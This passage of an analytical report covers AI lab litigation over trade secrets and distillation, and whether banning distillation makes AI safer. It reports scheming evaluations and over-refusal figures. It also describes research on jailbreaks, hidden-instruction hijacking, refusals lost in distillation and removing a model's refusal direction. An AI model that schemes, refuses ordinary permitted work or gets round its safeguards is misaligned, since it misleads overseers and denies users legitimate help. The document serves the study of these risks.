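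On July 13 xAI gave notice that it would appeal. Hours later OpenAI asked Lin to make xAI pay more than $1 million of OpenAI's legal costs (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI wants its legal fees from xAI, while Apple comes for OpenAI*). OpenAI argued that xAI had sued in bad faith to discourage its employees from joining a rival (Daily Journal, 2026, *OpenAI seeks $1M in fees, accuses xAI of bad-faith trade secrets suit*). A lawsuit can punish people even if the company that brings it loses. Li lost a job offer, and an engineer who read about that might well hesitate to join a rival, whatever xAI intended.

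Apple sued OpenAI that same month over a similar claim. It alleges that OpenAI used stolen confidential information to "jumpstart its hardware efforts" (Zimmermann, 2026, *Apple sues OpenAI over 'pervasive' theft of trade secrets*). The dispute is about devices rather than AI models.

### The Apple deal

In another of Musk's cases, xAI and X Corp, his social media company, sued Apple and OpenAI in a federal court in Texas in August 2025 over Apple's decision to build ChatGPT into its devices. The plaintiffs alleged that the two companies had conspired to monopolise the markets for smartphones and AI chatbots, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Elon Musk's X Corp, SpaceXAI resolve Antitrust Lawsuit Against Apple* (2026). An iPhone owner who already has ChatGPT on the phone has less reason to install Grok, xAI's chatbot.

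In the autumn of 2025, the judge refused to dismiss the case, without deciding whether the allegations were true. On September 14, 2026, Musk's companies dropped their claims against Apple but kept the ones against OpenAI, which must now defend the arrangement without Apple. Neither side disclosed the terms (Constantin, 2026, *xAI dismisses its Apple claims, with no terms disclosed*). OpenAI asked to see the settlement, but the court refused because the settlement was not relevant to the remaining claims (Law360, *OpenAI Can't See SpaceXAI, Apple Antitrust Settlement Terms*).

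### OpenAI's founding purpose

Musk helped found OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit that would develop AI for the good of humanity, and gave it about $38 million. In his suit, he accused OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, of breaking that promise by turning the nonprofit into a moneymaking business. One claim was breach of charitable trust, or misusing money given for a charitable purpose. Musk wanted the court to make OpenAI and Microsoft, its largest early investor, give up as much as $180 billion in gains, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Other outlets put the sum at $134 billion or $150 billion.

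After about three weeks of trial in Oakland, California, the nine jurors took less than two hours on May 18, 2026, to reject Musk's claims against OpenAI, finding that he had missed the three-year deadline for suing. The jury was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its finding the same day, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). On the verdict form, the jurors answered only the questions about timing (The Decoder, 2026). Musk called the result a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal.

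This case came the closest of the three to AI safety. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* reports that each side accused the other at trial of not caring enough about it. Because Musk sued too late, the verdict did not settle whether OpenAI abandoned its mission or whether a court could have made it keep to that mission. A ruling for Musk on those questions might have encouraged other donors to hold AI nonprofits to their founding promises. It would have helped ordinary competitors less, since Musk's claim rested on money he gave OpenAI years before he started xAI.

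### Musk's testimony about distillation

On April 30, the third day of the trial, OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt asked Musk whether he knew what distillation was. "It means to use one AI model to train another AI model," Musk replied, according to WIRED's *Elon Musk Seemingly Admits xAI Has Used OpenAI’s Models*. Savitt asked whether xAI had done that with OpenAI, and Musk answered that generally all the AI companies did. When Savitt suggested that this was a yes, Musk said, "Partly."

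Savitt then asked whether xAI had used OpenAI's technology in any way in its development. Musk answered that using other AIs to validate one's own was standard practice. This second answer describes something much less serious, since a lab can validate a model without training it on anyone's answers.

"Partly" could mean that xAI trained some of its models this way, that it used OpenAI's answers for some of the training data, or that Musk didn't want to say yes. He did not say which models xAI had trained, when, or how many answers it had used. Even so, the admission is strong evidence about xAI, because Musk made it under oath and against his own company's interest. His remark about everyone else is weaker evidence, because he had an obvious reason to make xAI's conduct sound normal and he named no other company.

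xAI's breach alone doesn't prove that American labs have no norm against distilling each other's models, just as drivers who speed still know the limit. But Musk didn't deny the practice or apologise for it. He defended it as common, which is what people tend to do when they don't expect their peers to condemn them. OpenAI's lawyer, on the other hand, evidently expected the answer to embarrass him. Semafor's *Elon Musk admits xAI distilled OpenAI models* (2026) described distillation as common in the industry but "less and less accepted", which would account for both attitudes.

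Four months after Musk's admission, OpenAI cited his testimony as a reason to stop supplying Cursor. It has not publicly sued xAI for distillation, even though its own lawyer had obtained the hardest evidence to get.

### Why no lab has sued over distillation

As of early December 2026, no lab appears to have publicly sued another over distillation, despite serious public accusations against DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. A private claim is possible, since OpenAI's and Anthropic's contracts send most disputes to arbitration, which outsiders may never hear about.

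In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024), Mark Lemley of Stanford and Peter Henderson of Princeton observed that people constantly broke AI developers' terms, and that developers had suspended some accounts but had never sought damages or a court order. They thought this was probably because the terms might not be enforceable. A lab could try at least four kinds of claim, and each has a weakness.

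#### Breach of contract

The obvious claim is that the rival broke its promise not to train on the answers. This claim is strongest against a company that opened an account in its own name. If the rival bought access through a reseller, the reseller made the promise, so the lab would have to show more, such as that the rival knowingly induced the reseller to break it.

The lab would also have to prove how much money it lost because of the breach. A court awarding contract damages tries to put the lab in the position it would have been in if the distiller had followed the contract. In that case, the distiller would have bought fewer answers, and the lab would have earned less from it. The lab's losses therefore have to come from elsewhere, mainly from customers who left for the rival's improved model.

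That loss can shrink quickly. Suppose a rival's model attracts 1,000 customers from a lab, each worth $5,000 in profit, and the lab asks for $5 million. The rival's expert replies that 700 of them would have switched anyway because the model was cheap, and that another 200 would have gone to a third company. That leaves 100 customers and $500,000. If the lab also made $200,000 in profit by selling the rival the answers, its net loss is $300,000. To dispute the expert's figures, the lab would have to show how much distillation improved the rival's model, which only the rival can measure.

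A lab could avoid some of this by setting the damages for a breach in the contract. X's terms of service charge people who copy posts in bulk $15,000 for every million posts. Courts enforce such clauses if the sum is a reasonable estimate of the harm, but not if it is a penalty. A lab might instead ask a judge to stop the rival from selling the distilled model. Such an order would be worth much more than $300,000, but an American judge can't easily make a company in Hangzhou obey, and can't recall an open-weight model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

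#### Copyright

Copyright would solve the problem of the missing contract, because it binds people who never agreed to anything, but American law grants it only to human authors. A federal appeals court confirmed this in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), a case about a picture that its owner said a machine had made alone. When a distiller asks Claude why sales fell in March, no person writes the reply. The only person who might have contributed to it is the one who wrote the prompt, who works for the distiller.

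OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI also assign any rights they might have in their models' outputs to the customer. *Stealing the mind of a machine* (Karim, 2026) asks whether distillation is theft or just learning if nobody can own the answers. A lab that persuaded a court to protect machine-written text would still have to explain why training on it was unlawful, after telling other courts that its own training on novels and news articles was fair use.

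The lack of copyright can damage the contract claim too. State law governs contracts, and federal copyright law overrides state law that interferes with it, which is called preemption. In *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024), Musk's social media company sued a business that collected public posts in bulk and sold them. X's terms forbade this, but the posts belonged to its users. Judge William Alsup dismissed the suit, reasoning that X was trying to use its terms to control the copying of other people's work, which would have set up a private copyright system alongside the one Congress created.

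A distiller could make almost the same argument, because OpenAI uses a contract to decide who may copy answers it doesn't own.

OpenAI would have several replies. X's posts were open to anyone with a web browser, whereas an API customer has an account, pays for each answer and has accepted the terms. The ban on building a competing model also restricts how the customer uses the text, not only whether they copy it. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), a federal appeals court in Chicago enforced a similar restriction, a software licence term that barred commercial use of a telephone directory, although nobody could claim copyright in the listings. The court reasoned that a contract, unlike copyright, binds only the people who make it. An appeals court in New York took the opposite approach in *ML Genius v. Google* (2022), which concerned a website's ban on copying its song lyrics. Neither these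 rulings nor the decision of a single trial judge in *Bright Data* binds the courts in California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based.

So the contract claim is uncertain but not hopeless. Lemley and Henderson expect courts to be less willing to enforce terms against competition, the kind labs use against rivals, than terms against harmful use. They also think many of these restrictions should fail because they discourage honest research, limit competition and create something like ownership where Congress chose not to. They accept that developers would then have fewer tools against dangerous misuse, but would rather have legislators decide which uses to forbid.

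#### Trade secrets

The parameters of Claude or GPT are very likely trade secrets, but a distiller sees only the models' answers, which the labs sell to millions of people. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act also allows reverse engineering, which means working out how a product was made by studying it. A distiller can argue that it did this with a product it had bought.

The best answer to this comes from *Compulife v. Newman* (2020), a dispute about life insurance quotes. Compulife let the public look up quotes from its database one at a time, and a competitor used a program to collect millions of them. A federal appeals court in Atlanta held that taking enough public quotes could amount to stealing the secret database behind them. By the same reasoning, 28.8 million of Claude's answers might add up to something that no ordinary customer receives. The comparison is imperfect because the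 quotes were part of the database, while a model's answers are not part of its parameters.

A lab has a better claim when the distiller gets something that the lab hides, such as the concealed reasoning that OpenAI accused people working for Moonshot of extracting. The statute also counts misrepresentation as an improper way to acquire a secret, so it would help a lab's case if the distiller had opened accounts under false names.

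The lab would still have to show that the rival used what it took. Beck Reed Riden describes evidence that has worked in older cases. In *Autodesk v. ZWCAD*, the defendant's software allegedly had the same odd bugs as the plaintiff's. In *WeRide v. Kun Huang*, a start-up showed off advanced self-driving technology ten weeks after an employee left WeRide, and an expert testified that nobody could have developed it independently so fast. The judge accepted this as grounds for an early order against the start-up.

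Clues of this kind are harder to interpret in AI, where labs release models with new abilities all the time. China's Commerce Ministry has argued that Chinese models appear too soon after American ones to be copies. Under the reasoning in *WeRide*, a short gap could count against Moonshot, but only if the accusing lab could identify an ability in Kimi K3 that Moonshot had no time to develop on its own. A model that reproduces another's peculiar mistakes resembles the software in *Autodesk*, except that it might have picked up the mistakes from the public web.

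#### Computer misuse

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, punishes people who enter a computer without authorisation. A customer with a valid API key has authorisation. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a police officer who looked up a licence plate for money had not broken this law, because he was entitled to use the database, even for an improper purpose. A rival that uses a valid key to collect training data is in much the same position.

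That changes when the lab has told the rival to stay out. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), an appeals court in California held that Power Ventures broke the law by continuing to enter Facebook's systems after Facebook formally demanded that it stop. Operators who open new accounts under false names after a ban look much more like Power Ventures than the police officer. xAI's engineers might fall somewhere in between, if they did keep using Claude after Anthropic cut them off.

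Even a winning lab would recover mostly the cost of investigating and repairing its systems, and the act requires at least $5,000 of such losses for most claims of this kind. It was not written to compensate a company for losing customers to a rival's model. As with trade secrets, the lab's case would depend more on the rival's deception than on its training, so a court would be more willing to enforce a rule against sneaking back in than one against training on a model's outputs.

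### Courts compared with the other sanctions

A lab can close an account in minutes, but Musk's suit against OpenAI took nearly two years to reach a verdict. xAI's trade secret case lasted nine months before its second dismissal. OpenAI says it spent more than $1 million on that case, which never reached trial. A full trial over how two companies trained their models would cost far more, and the models might be obsolete by the end.

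One advantage of a lawsuit is that someone other than the accuser decides. Judge Lin twice asked what OpenAI itself had done, and found no good answer in xAI's complaint either time. No one had the power to ask that kind of question before Anthropic cut off Windsurf or OpenAI gave notice to Cursor. Courts also publish the reasons for their rulings, and other companies can learn from them. Engineers and recruiters at any lab can now see that a candidate can usually describe past work in an interview without exposing the new employer to a lawsuit.

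The larger difference is that once a lawsuit gets past the first stage, each side can demand the other's documents and question its staff under oath. If Anthropic sued Moonshot, Moonshot's lawyers would ask for the account records behind the accusation and the error rate of Anthropic's detector. They would also ask whether Anthropic had ever trained Claude on a competitor's answers. Musk went to court to expose OpenAI and ended up answering questions about xAI. Semafor called the trial a reminder of why technology companies don't usually sue each other.

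However, judges often let only the lawyers and outside experts see sensitive records, which would address much of the labs' concern about revealing their detection methods. The uncertain law and the difficulty of collecting damages from a Chinese company are enough to explain the labs' reluctance to sue, so that reluctance doesn't suggest the accusations are false.

A lab that sues to enforce its training ban also risks weakening other labs' bans. These bans discourage cautious companies as long as nobody knows whether a court would enforce them. If a judge followed *Bright Data* and struck down OpenAI's version, lawyers would cite the ruling against Anthropic's, Google's and xAI's.

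## Whether stopping distillation makes AI safer

If the courts struck down the labs' training bans, OpenAI and Anthropic would lose a commercial protection. The public might lose one too, if Anthropic is right about the dangers of distillation. When it accused three Chinese labs in February 2026, it warned that foreign labs could feed copied abilities into military, intelligence and surveillance systems. It added that the risk would multiply if they released the copies for anyone to download. The argument has four premises:

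1. Distillation gives a student model dangerous abilities that it would otherwise lack or gain later.
2. It doesn't give the student the teacher's safeguards.
3. The resulting models spread to people whom nobody can control.
4. Enforcement slows this down enough to matter.

A lab can defend the ban as protection for its sales just by showing that distillation helps competitors, but it needs all four premises to defend the ban as a safety measure.

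### What a student learns

Early research suggested that a student mostly copied its teacher's style. For *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues trained models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of imitation data, mostly ChatGPT's answers. Paid raters judged about 70% of the students' answers to be at least as good as ChatGPT's. But the students had learned to sound confident and well organised while getting facts wrong. Increasing the amount of general imitation data did not improve their scores on standard tests of knowledge and coding, and sometimes lowered them.

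Copying a single skill worked much better. When Gudibande and colleagues trained a student on about 6,000 examples of one kind of factual question, it came close to ChatGPT's accuracy on questions of that kind. They concluded that developers of open models would gain more by building better base models than by collecting more ChatGPT answers.

Distillers now have better training data and use far more of it. A student model trained on reasoning traces, the working that models such as R1 write out, can learn how to reach an answer as well as what the answer looks like. RLHF Book's *Lecture 7* compares Stanford Alpaca, a 2023 dataset of about 10 million tokens, with OpenThoughts 3, a 2025 dataset of about 10 billion.

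Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) describe in *OpenThoughts* how that collection grew. They tested each version by training a model of about 7 billion parameters on it. AIME is an American school mathematics competition, and GPQA Diamond is a set of graduate-level science questions.

| Student | Training examples | AIME 2025 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bespoke-Stratos-7B | 17,000 | 12.7% | 31.8% |
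| OpenThinker-7B | 114,000 | 25.3% | 44.1% |
| OpenThinker2-7B | about 1 million | 38.7% | 47.0% |
| OpenThinker3-7B | 1.2 million | 53.3% | 53.7% |

The last version also scored 51% on LiveCodeBench, a programming test. The final jump came with only a fifth more examples, so more data doesn't explain all of the improvement. Guha and colleagues had run more than 1,000 experiments on how to choose questions and teachers, and found that QwQ-32B, an Alibaba model, was a better teacher than DeepSeek-R1 even though R1 scored higher. Anyone can download either teacher, so a lab can use this method without an account at OpenAI or Anthropic.

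Small collections can work too. *s1* (2025) cut 59,000 examples down to 1,000, still got strong reasoning from the student, and reported that its scores rose when it had longer to think. *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (2025) found the same pattern in models that nobody had distilled, and traced it mainly to the way the experimenters cut the models' thinking short. The 1,000 traces may have improved the student's reasoning, but they didn't produce that pattern.

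### How much the Chinese labs gained

These experiments used small student models with plenty of room to improve. A leading lab starts with a much stronger model and its own training methods, so the same data may help it less.

Nathan Lambert, who helped build the open model Olmo 3, tried to estimate distillation's effect in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* after Anthropic's February accusation. Lambert considered DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges negligible. Assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, Lambert estimated a total of 150 to 400 billion tokens for Moonshot and MiniMax. Olmo 3's comparable training collection had 20 billion. Lambert thought this much data could meaningfully improve a model but wouldn't call it "a crucial factor" in the labs' abilities.

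A small model with little training in reasoning gains much more from its first 100,000 traces than a large model that can already reason, so OpenThinker-7B's large improvement from only 114,000 examples does not contradict the DeepSeek estimate. DeepSeek also used some of its exchanges for other things, such as grading answers.

Lambert gave another reason for doubt in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, arguing that distillation helps most at the start of post-training, when a lab introduces its model to a new kind of problem. The model then goes through a long period of reinforcement learning, in which it has to make its own attempts, and Claude's answers can't replace those. As labs spend more on reinforcement learning, distillation contributes a smaller share of the final result. Lambert also argued that Fable 5 came out too late to have affected Kimi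 K3 much, despite the White House's accusation.

Others reach the same broad conclusion but differ on how much distillation helps. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, calls distilled data "fantastic" for starting a model's training in reasoning, but doubts that losing it would hold Chinese labs back much. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, gives distillation more credit in *On Kimi K3*. He thinks Moonshot clearly used it to build K3, probably with Fable as the main teacher, but that it is far from a full explanation of how K3 was built. K3 is also very large, at 2.8 trillion parameters, and an early estimate of its overall ability fell exactly on the existing trend for Chinese models. K3 therefore needs no special explanation, though distillation could have been supporting the trend all along.

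According to Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, DeepSeek has said publicly that some web pages in its training data contained answers from OpenAI's models, but that it did not intentionally add such answers during the "cooldown" phase of pre-training. This denial covers only that phase, and distillation usually helps most in later phases.

None of these estimates measures dangerous abilities separately, and those may not follow the general pattern. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested K3's hacking skills in July 2026. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 never reached the most serious level of attack in 41 tasks, while the best models reached it in 20 on average. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 got to step 17 of 32 on average,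 against 28.5 for the best American models, though it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain the model's weakness, and Mowshowitz discusses the same idea. Claude refuses many requests for help with hacking, so a distiller gets few such answers to train on. If this is right, a teacher model's safeguards protect against copying as well as misuse, but the protection is incomplete. In *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs*, Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026) trained an open model on a safeguarded model's harmless answers and recovered about 40% of the gap in one dangerous capability.

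### Whether refusals survive

A model's refusals appear only when somebody asks for something it should refuse. A distiller who collects answers about sales figures or computer code therefore gets few refusals for the student model to learn from. The training may also weaken the student's existing tendency to refuse.

Jahan and Sun (2025), in *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs*, distilled Meditron-7B, a medical model. They collected its answers to 25,000 harmless questions and used them to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, at a cost of about $12. When given harmful medical prompts, the trained Llama model answered 86% of them unsafely, compared with 66% for Meditron-7B and 46% for the Llama model before this training.

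The training removed much of the student's own caution, in addition to failing to pass on Meditron's safeguards. But Meditron was a poor example of a well-protected teacher, since it failed two-thirds of the prompts. The hand-written test set also had only 50 prompts.

*Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) found the same decline in safety in several families of models. Student models became better at ordinary tasks but more willing to comply with harmful requests, even though the distillation tasks were benign. The fixed wording placed around each training question made the decline worse.

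A buyer who sees only text may have particular trouble copying refusals. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) trained teacher models to refuse whenever a hidden trigger appeared in the prompt. Student models that learned from the teachers' text picked up little of this habit, while those that learned from the probabilities behind each word could pick up much more.

In other experiments, distilled models did better on some measures and worse on others. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) compared models distilled from a reasoning teacher with ordinary instruction-trained models. The distilled models produced more stereotypes in response to benign prompts (10.5% against 4.9%) and refused far more harmless moral questions (32% against 0.5%). But in one privacy test they leaked information 5% of the time, against 22% for the ordinary models. In *DART* (2026), a student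 model learned its teacher's reasoning, but the teacher's safety properties "did not transfer automatically".

A developer can deliberately use distillation to teach safe behaviour. *SafeSteer* (2026) modified a teacher so heavily that it refused nearly all of 805 harmless requests, then used it to train students in safe behaviour. The students did not become overcautious. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) found that different teachers produced students with different levels of safety, and that a larger or more capable teacher did not always produce a safer student.

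Anthropic's premise is therefore mostly right about refusals if the distiller does nothing to preserve them. But a distiller that wants safeguards can add them afterwards, as Anthropic and OpenAI must for their own models.

### When good behaviour comes too

Safety depends on whether a model refuses harmful requests and also on how it acts when its goal conflicts with someone's welfare. Tang and Yen (2026) tested the second in *Imprinting*, using two versions they made of the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. In scenarios where an AI manager could reach its goal by risking harm to people, one version avoided the harm 56% of the time and the other 25%.

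Both versions then answered the same science and general reasoning questions. Tang and Yen kept only the correct answers and used them to train smaller models from other developers or earlier generations. The answers contained no harmful requests or refusals. Even so, one student model avoided harm 59% of the time after learning from the cautious teacher and 31% after learning from the reckless one.

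The signal was hard to spot because the two teachers would have chosen different next tokens at about 2% of the positions in the text, and these were often ordinary words such as "how" or "held". Leaving those tokens out of training cut the gap between two such students from 28 percentage points to 20, and between another pair from 23 to 10. Supervised training on safety examples afterwards made the students less cautious. Preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour better answers over worse ones, made them more cautious but didn't eliminate the gap.

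If Claude behaves like the cautious teacher, a lab that trains on its answers might unintentionally copy some of its caution. K3 may be an example, since it scored almost as well as Claude on a test of sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users. Mowshowitz wondered how much of K3's score came from distillation. Moonshot might equally have trained K3 not to flatter people.

The effect was weaker when Tang and Yen used a teacher from the French company Mistral, and the cautious teacher did not consistently make students better at refusing harmful requests. Students of the cautious Qwen teacher also avoided some harmless actions. These results suggest that a copy of Claude might be more reluctant to harm people to achieve a goal, but still help a criminal who asks.

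The ban could then make AI less safe, because a lab that loses access to Claude may switch to a teacher model with worse behavior, which its student may copy. Nobody has shown this happening in a commercial model, but it follows from the same experiment that makes careless distillation look risky.

### Government tests of the accused labs' models

In September 2025, CAISI reported that R1-0528, the most secure of the three models it tested from the Chinese company DeepSeek, answered 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak. The American models in the comparison answered 8%. Programs built on R1-0528 were also 12 times as likely as those built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions hidden in the material they were processing.

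CAISI's summary for Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking covered the model's abilities and political censorship but included no misuse test. In July 2026, the British and American testers looked at Moonshot's safeguards more directly by asking K3 to develop attacks and break into simulated networks, and the safeguards did not stop it from trying.

Z.AI, another company that the American security agencies accused of distillation, did better. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 requests with an obviously malicious hacking purpose, even when testers used jailbreaks. None of the publicly known hijacking attacks worked on it. But when no criminal purpose was stated, it never refused any of ten tasks that involved writing working attacks, and it answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did.

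Comparing the companies casts doubt on distillation as the main explanation. The agencies accused both DeepSeek and Z.AI, yet CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was potentially more robust than the other Chinese open-weight models it had tested. Z.AI may have distilled less or worked harder on safeguards.

The tests can't separate these causes, because nobody has an otherwise identical R1 or GLM-5.2 trained without American models' answers.

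The comparison also depends on how labs sell their models. In the GLM-5.2 evaluation, CAISI tested the American models' safeguards as customers encounter them, with separate filters that inspect requests and replies. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers from the downloaded parameters. Part of the gap may therefore come from these filters, which a distiller could not have copied because they are not part of the teacher model. Z.AI or Moonshot could add similar filters to its own service, but people who run the model themselves can leave them off.

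Open release alone doesn't explain the weak results either. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that CAISI ran the DeepSeek models from downloaded parameters, and its American comparison group included gpt-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI. CAISI's combined figure of 8% doesn't show how gpt-oss did by itself. Still, a developer can train an open-weight model to refuse harmful requests before releasing it.

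People with access to a model's parameters can remove those refusals. *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* (2026) summarises research that found refusal corresponds to a single direction in a model's internal activity, which they can suppress. CAISI notes that its results for open-weight models show only how easily people can misuse them through prompts, so the real risk may be higher.

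This creates a problem for Anthropic's argument. Even if Moonshot had copied every one of Claude's refusals into K3, a determined criminal could have removed them once Moonshot released the parameters. If Moonshot had kept K3 on its own servers, K3 would have needed good safeguards, but Moonshot could also have monitored users and closed accounts. The loss of safeguards in distillation therefore matters most for models whose weights aren't released. For open-weight models, the dangerous abilities and the developer's decision to release the weights matter more.

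Developers can choose when and how to release their models. Z.AI delayed the public release of GLM-5.3's parameters by two weeks to test and strengthen its controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that the company also reserved the most sensitive hacking features for vetted security partners. The delay could give software companies time to fix some flaws, but it can't stop people from altering the model after release.

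### How much time enforcement buys

Enforcement has to work before a lab releases a model's parameters, because nobody can recall them afterwards. At best, enforcement delays when a dangerous ability becomes available to everyone.

Chinese models already arrive some months after comparable American ones. CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier in general ability. UK AISI tested open-weight models on narrow hacking tasks and long simulated attacks. According to Mowshowitz, it estimated before K3 that they were four to seven months behind, down from six to ten a year earlier.

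A longer gap between leading and open-weight models would help if defenders used it well. Suppose an open-weight model normally matches a leading model's hacking skill after six months, and training without Claude's answers would delay it by another month. Defenders would have seven months to use the leading model to find and repair weaknesses before criminals got a similar tool. The extra month might be valuable for hospital software that takes months to update, but it would do little for a flaw that nobody plans to fix.

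The size of the delay is the weakest part of the safety case. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that the end of distillation would be only a "temporary setback", worst for independent labs and milder for large technology companies with plenty of their own data. Lambert thinks that stopping distillation would be far harder than restricting chip sales and would have less effect. Even if Anthropic's new technical defences hold, distillers can turn to another seller or distill from an open-weight model.

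### Who else the ban stops

The ban also applies to companies that might make safe models. *America's Open-Model Paradox*, by the investment firm Sequoia Capital, gives the example of Thinking Machines, an American AI company that used data generated by Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to start the later training of its Inkling model. This was legal, but the American labs' terms prohibit using answers from GPT or Claude in the same way. Sequoia uses the example to argue for a legal way to learn from American models.

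That arrangement may be worse for safety than direct distillation from Claude. Thinking Machines can add its own safeguards to Inkling, but if Tang and Yen's results apply to larger models, some of Kimi's habits might survive them. A rule meant to stop careless companies from copying Claude has encouraged at least one Western company to learn from a Chinese model instead. Anthropic could reduce this risk by licensing Claude's answers to developers that meet a published safety standard.

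Open-weight models also help the people who study and defend AI systems. Tang and Yen could track the tokens that carried their teacher models' habits because they had the models' parameters, which Anthropic does not release for Claude. Most of the evidence that distillation weakens refusals also comes from open-weight models. According to The Stack's *Might Chinese labs have uncovered this reasoning-block decryption method first?*, Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, turned to GLM-5.2 during a hacking incident involving OpenAI.

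These benefits don't depend on whether a Chinese lab copied Claude, because researchers could also get them from open-weight models built without unauthorized distillation. But they are a reason not to assume that every delay in open models makes AI safer.

### Evidence that would separate safety from sales

Anthropic could run the most direct experiment itself by training four copies of one base model. The first would be trained on Claude's harmless answers, the second on Claude's answers and refusals, and the third on an open-weight model's answers. The fourth would get the same amount of training without a teacher model. Outside testers could compare the copies' dangerous abilities, refusals and conduct. If the first copy gained much more dangerous ability than the third and fourth, access to Claude would matter for safety. If the second kept its refusals, Anthropic would have a reason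 to license refusals to rivals instead of withholding all of Claude's output.

Labs could also publish results from distilling their own models. OpenAI could report how often a small model refused dangerous requests before and after distillation from a larger one, and again after separate safety training. These figures would show how much protection distillation removes and how easily a developer can restore it.

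The effect of enforcement on rivals is harder to measure. One method would be to record how many months each lab trails the frontier, before and after Anthropic introduced its new defences. If $g$ is a group's average gap, the effect would be

$$(g^{\text{distillers}}_{\text{after}} - g^{\text{distillers}}_{\text{before}}) - (g^{\text{others}}_{\text{after}} - g^{\text{others}}_{\text{before}}).$$

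Comparing Chinese labs that distilled with those that didn't would help remove the effect of November's restrictions on computing power, if the restrictions affected both groups equally. For example, if the distillers' gap grew from six months to nine while the other labs' grew from eight to nine, the defences would have added about two months. But there are few labs to compare, and outsiders don't know which ones stopped distilling.

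Researchers should calculate this separately for dangerous and merely profitable skills. If the gap grew in biology and hacking, enforcement probably improved safety. If it grew only in office work and ordinary programming, enforcement protected the American labs' sales without much safety benefit. Coding is hard to classify because it is both Claude's most valuable commercial skill and the basis of hacking.

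A lab concerned mainly about missing safeguards should be willing to license its model's answers to a rival that restores those safeguards and passes an independent test. If the lab still refuses, its motive looks commercial, unless it believes that faster AI progress is itself dangerous, as Anthropic suggested when it restricted Fable.

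## How labs test and criticise each other's safety practice

A lab that wanted to license its answers only to careful rivals would need someone to judge which rivals are careful. Labs already make such judgements in public when they test each other's models and criticise each other's releases. These judgements bear more directly on safety than complaints about copying do, but a lab that calls a competitor reckless may also win its customers. Three questions help distinguish enforcing a norm from marketing: whether the critic had the standard before the rival fell short of it, whether the critic applies it to its friends and itself, and whether the rival then changed its behaviour.

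### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other

In summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's public models, and they published the results together on August 27. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 and compared them with its own GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 and its reasoning models o3 and o4-mini.

Both labs loosened some of the filters that normally sit outside the model so that testers could see what the model itself would do. With the filters on, a blocked request might only show that a filter had caught it. Ordinary customers can't turn these filters off, so a lab can run this kind of test only on a rival that agrees to it.

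| Area | What OpenAI did | What it found |
|---|---|---|
| Obeying the right instructions | Hid a password in the model's instructions, then tried to trick the model into revealing it | Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 all got a perfect score |
| Jailbreaking | Asked 60 forbidden questions, each in about 20 disguises | Both labs' reasoning models mostly resisted; GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 gave way more often |
| Hallucination | Asked factual questions without letting the model search the web | The Claude models declined up to 70% of questions; o3 and o4-mini answered far more and made more errors |
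| Scheming | Ran 13 simulated jobs 100 times each, with a reason to deceive built into every job | o3 and Sonnet 4 schemed least; the two labs came out almost level |

OpenAI questioned a test result that favoured its own models. On the jailbreaking test, an automatic grader scored Claude slightly below o3 and o4-mini, but OpenAI's staff read a large selection of the answers and attributed most of the gap to the grader's errors. In one case, a landlord wanted a polite way to turn away families and disabled people. Opus 4 replied with lawful criteria for choosing tenants, and the grader marked this as a failure because it wasn't a flat refusal. Claude did have some real weaknesses, such as being more easily fooled than o3 when someone rephrased a harmful question as one about the past.

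The tests also favoured Claude because OpenAI's testers had found many of the trick conversations by attacking OpenAI's models, then replayed them to Claude word for word. Most of the scheming tasks came from similar attacks on OpenAI's smaller reasoning models. An attack tuned to one model usually works less well on another, so Claude might have scored lower if the testers had developed their attacks against it.

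Which model did better on the hallucination tests depends on whether a user wants fewer wrong answers or more right ones. OpenAI found that on one set of questions, o3 and the Claude models had about the same ratio of right answers to wrong ones. If that ratio were one to one, a model that answered 30 out of 100 questions would get 15 wrong, while a model that answered 90 would get 45 wrong but also three times as many right. Either lab could report its results accurately and still call its own model the safer or the more useful one.

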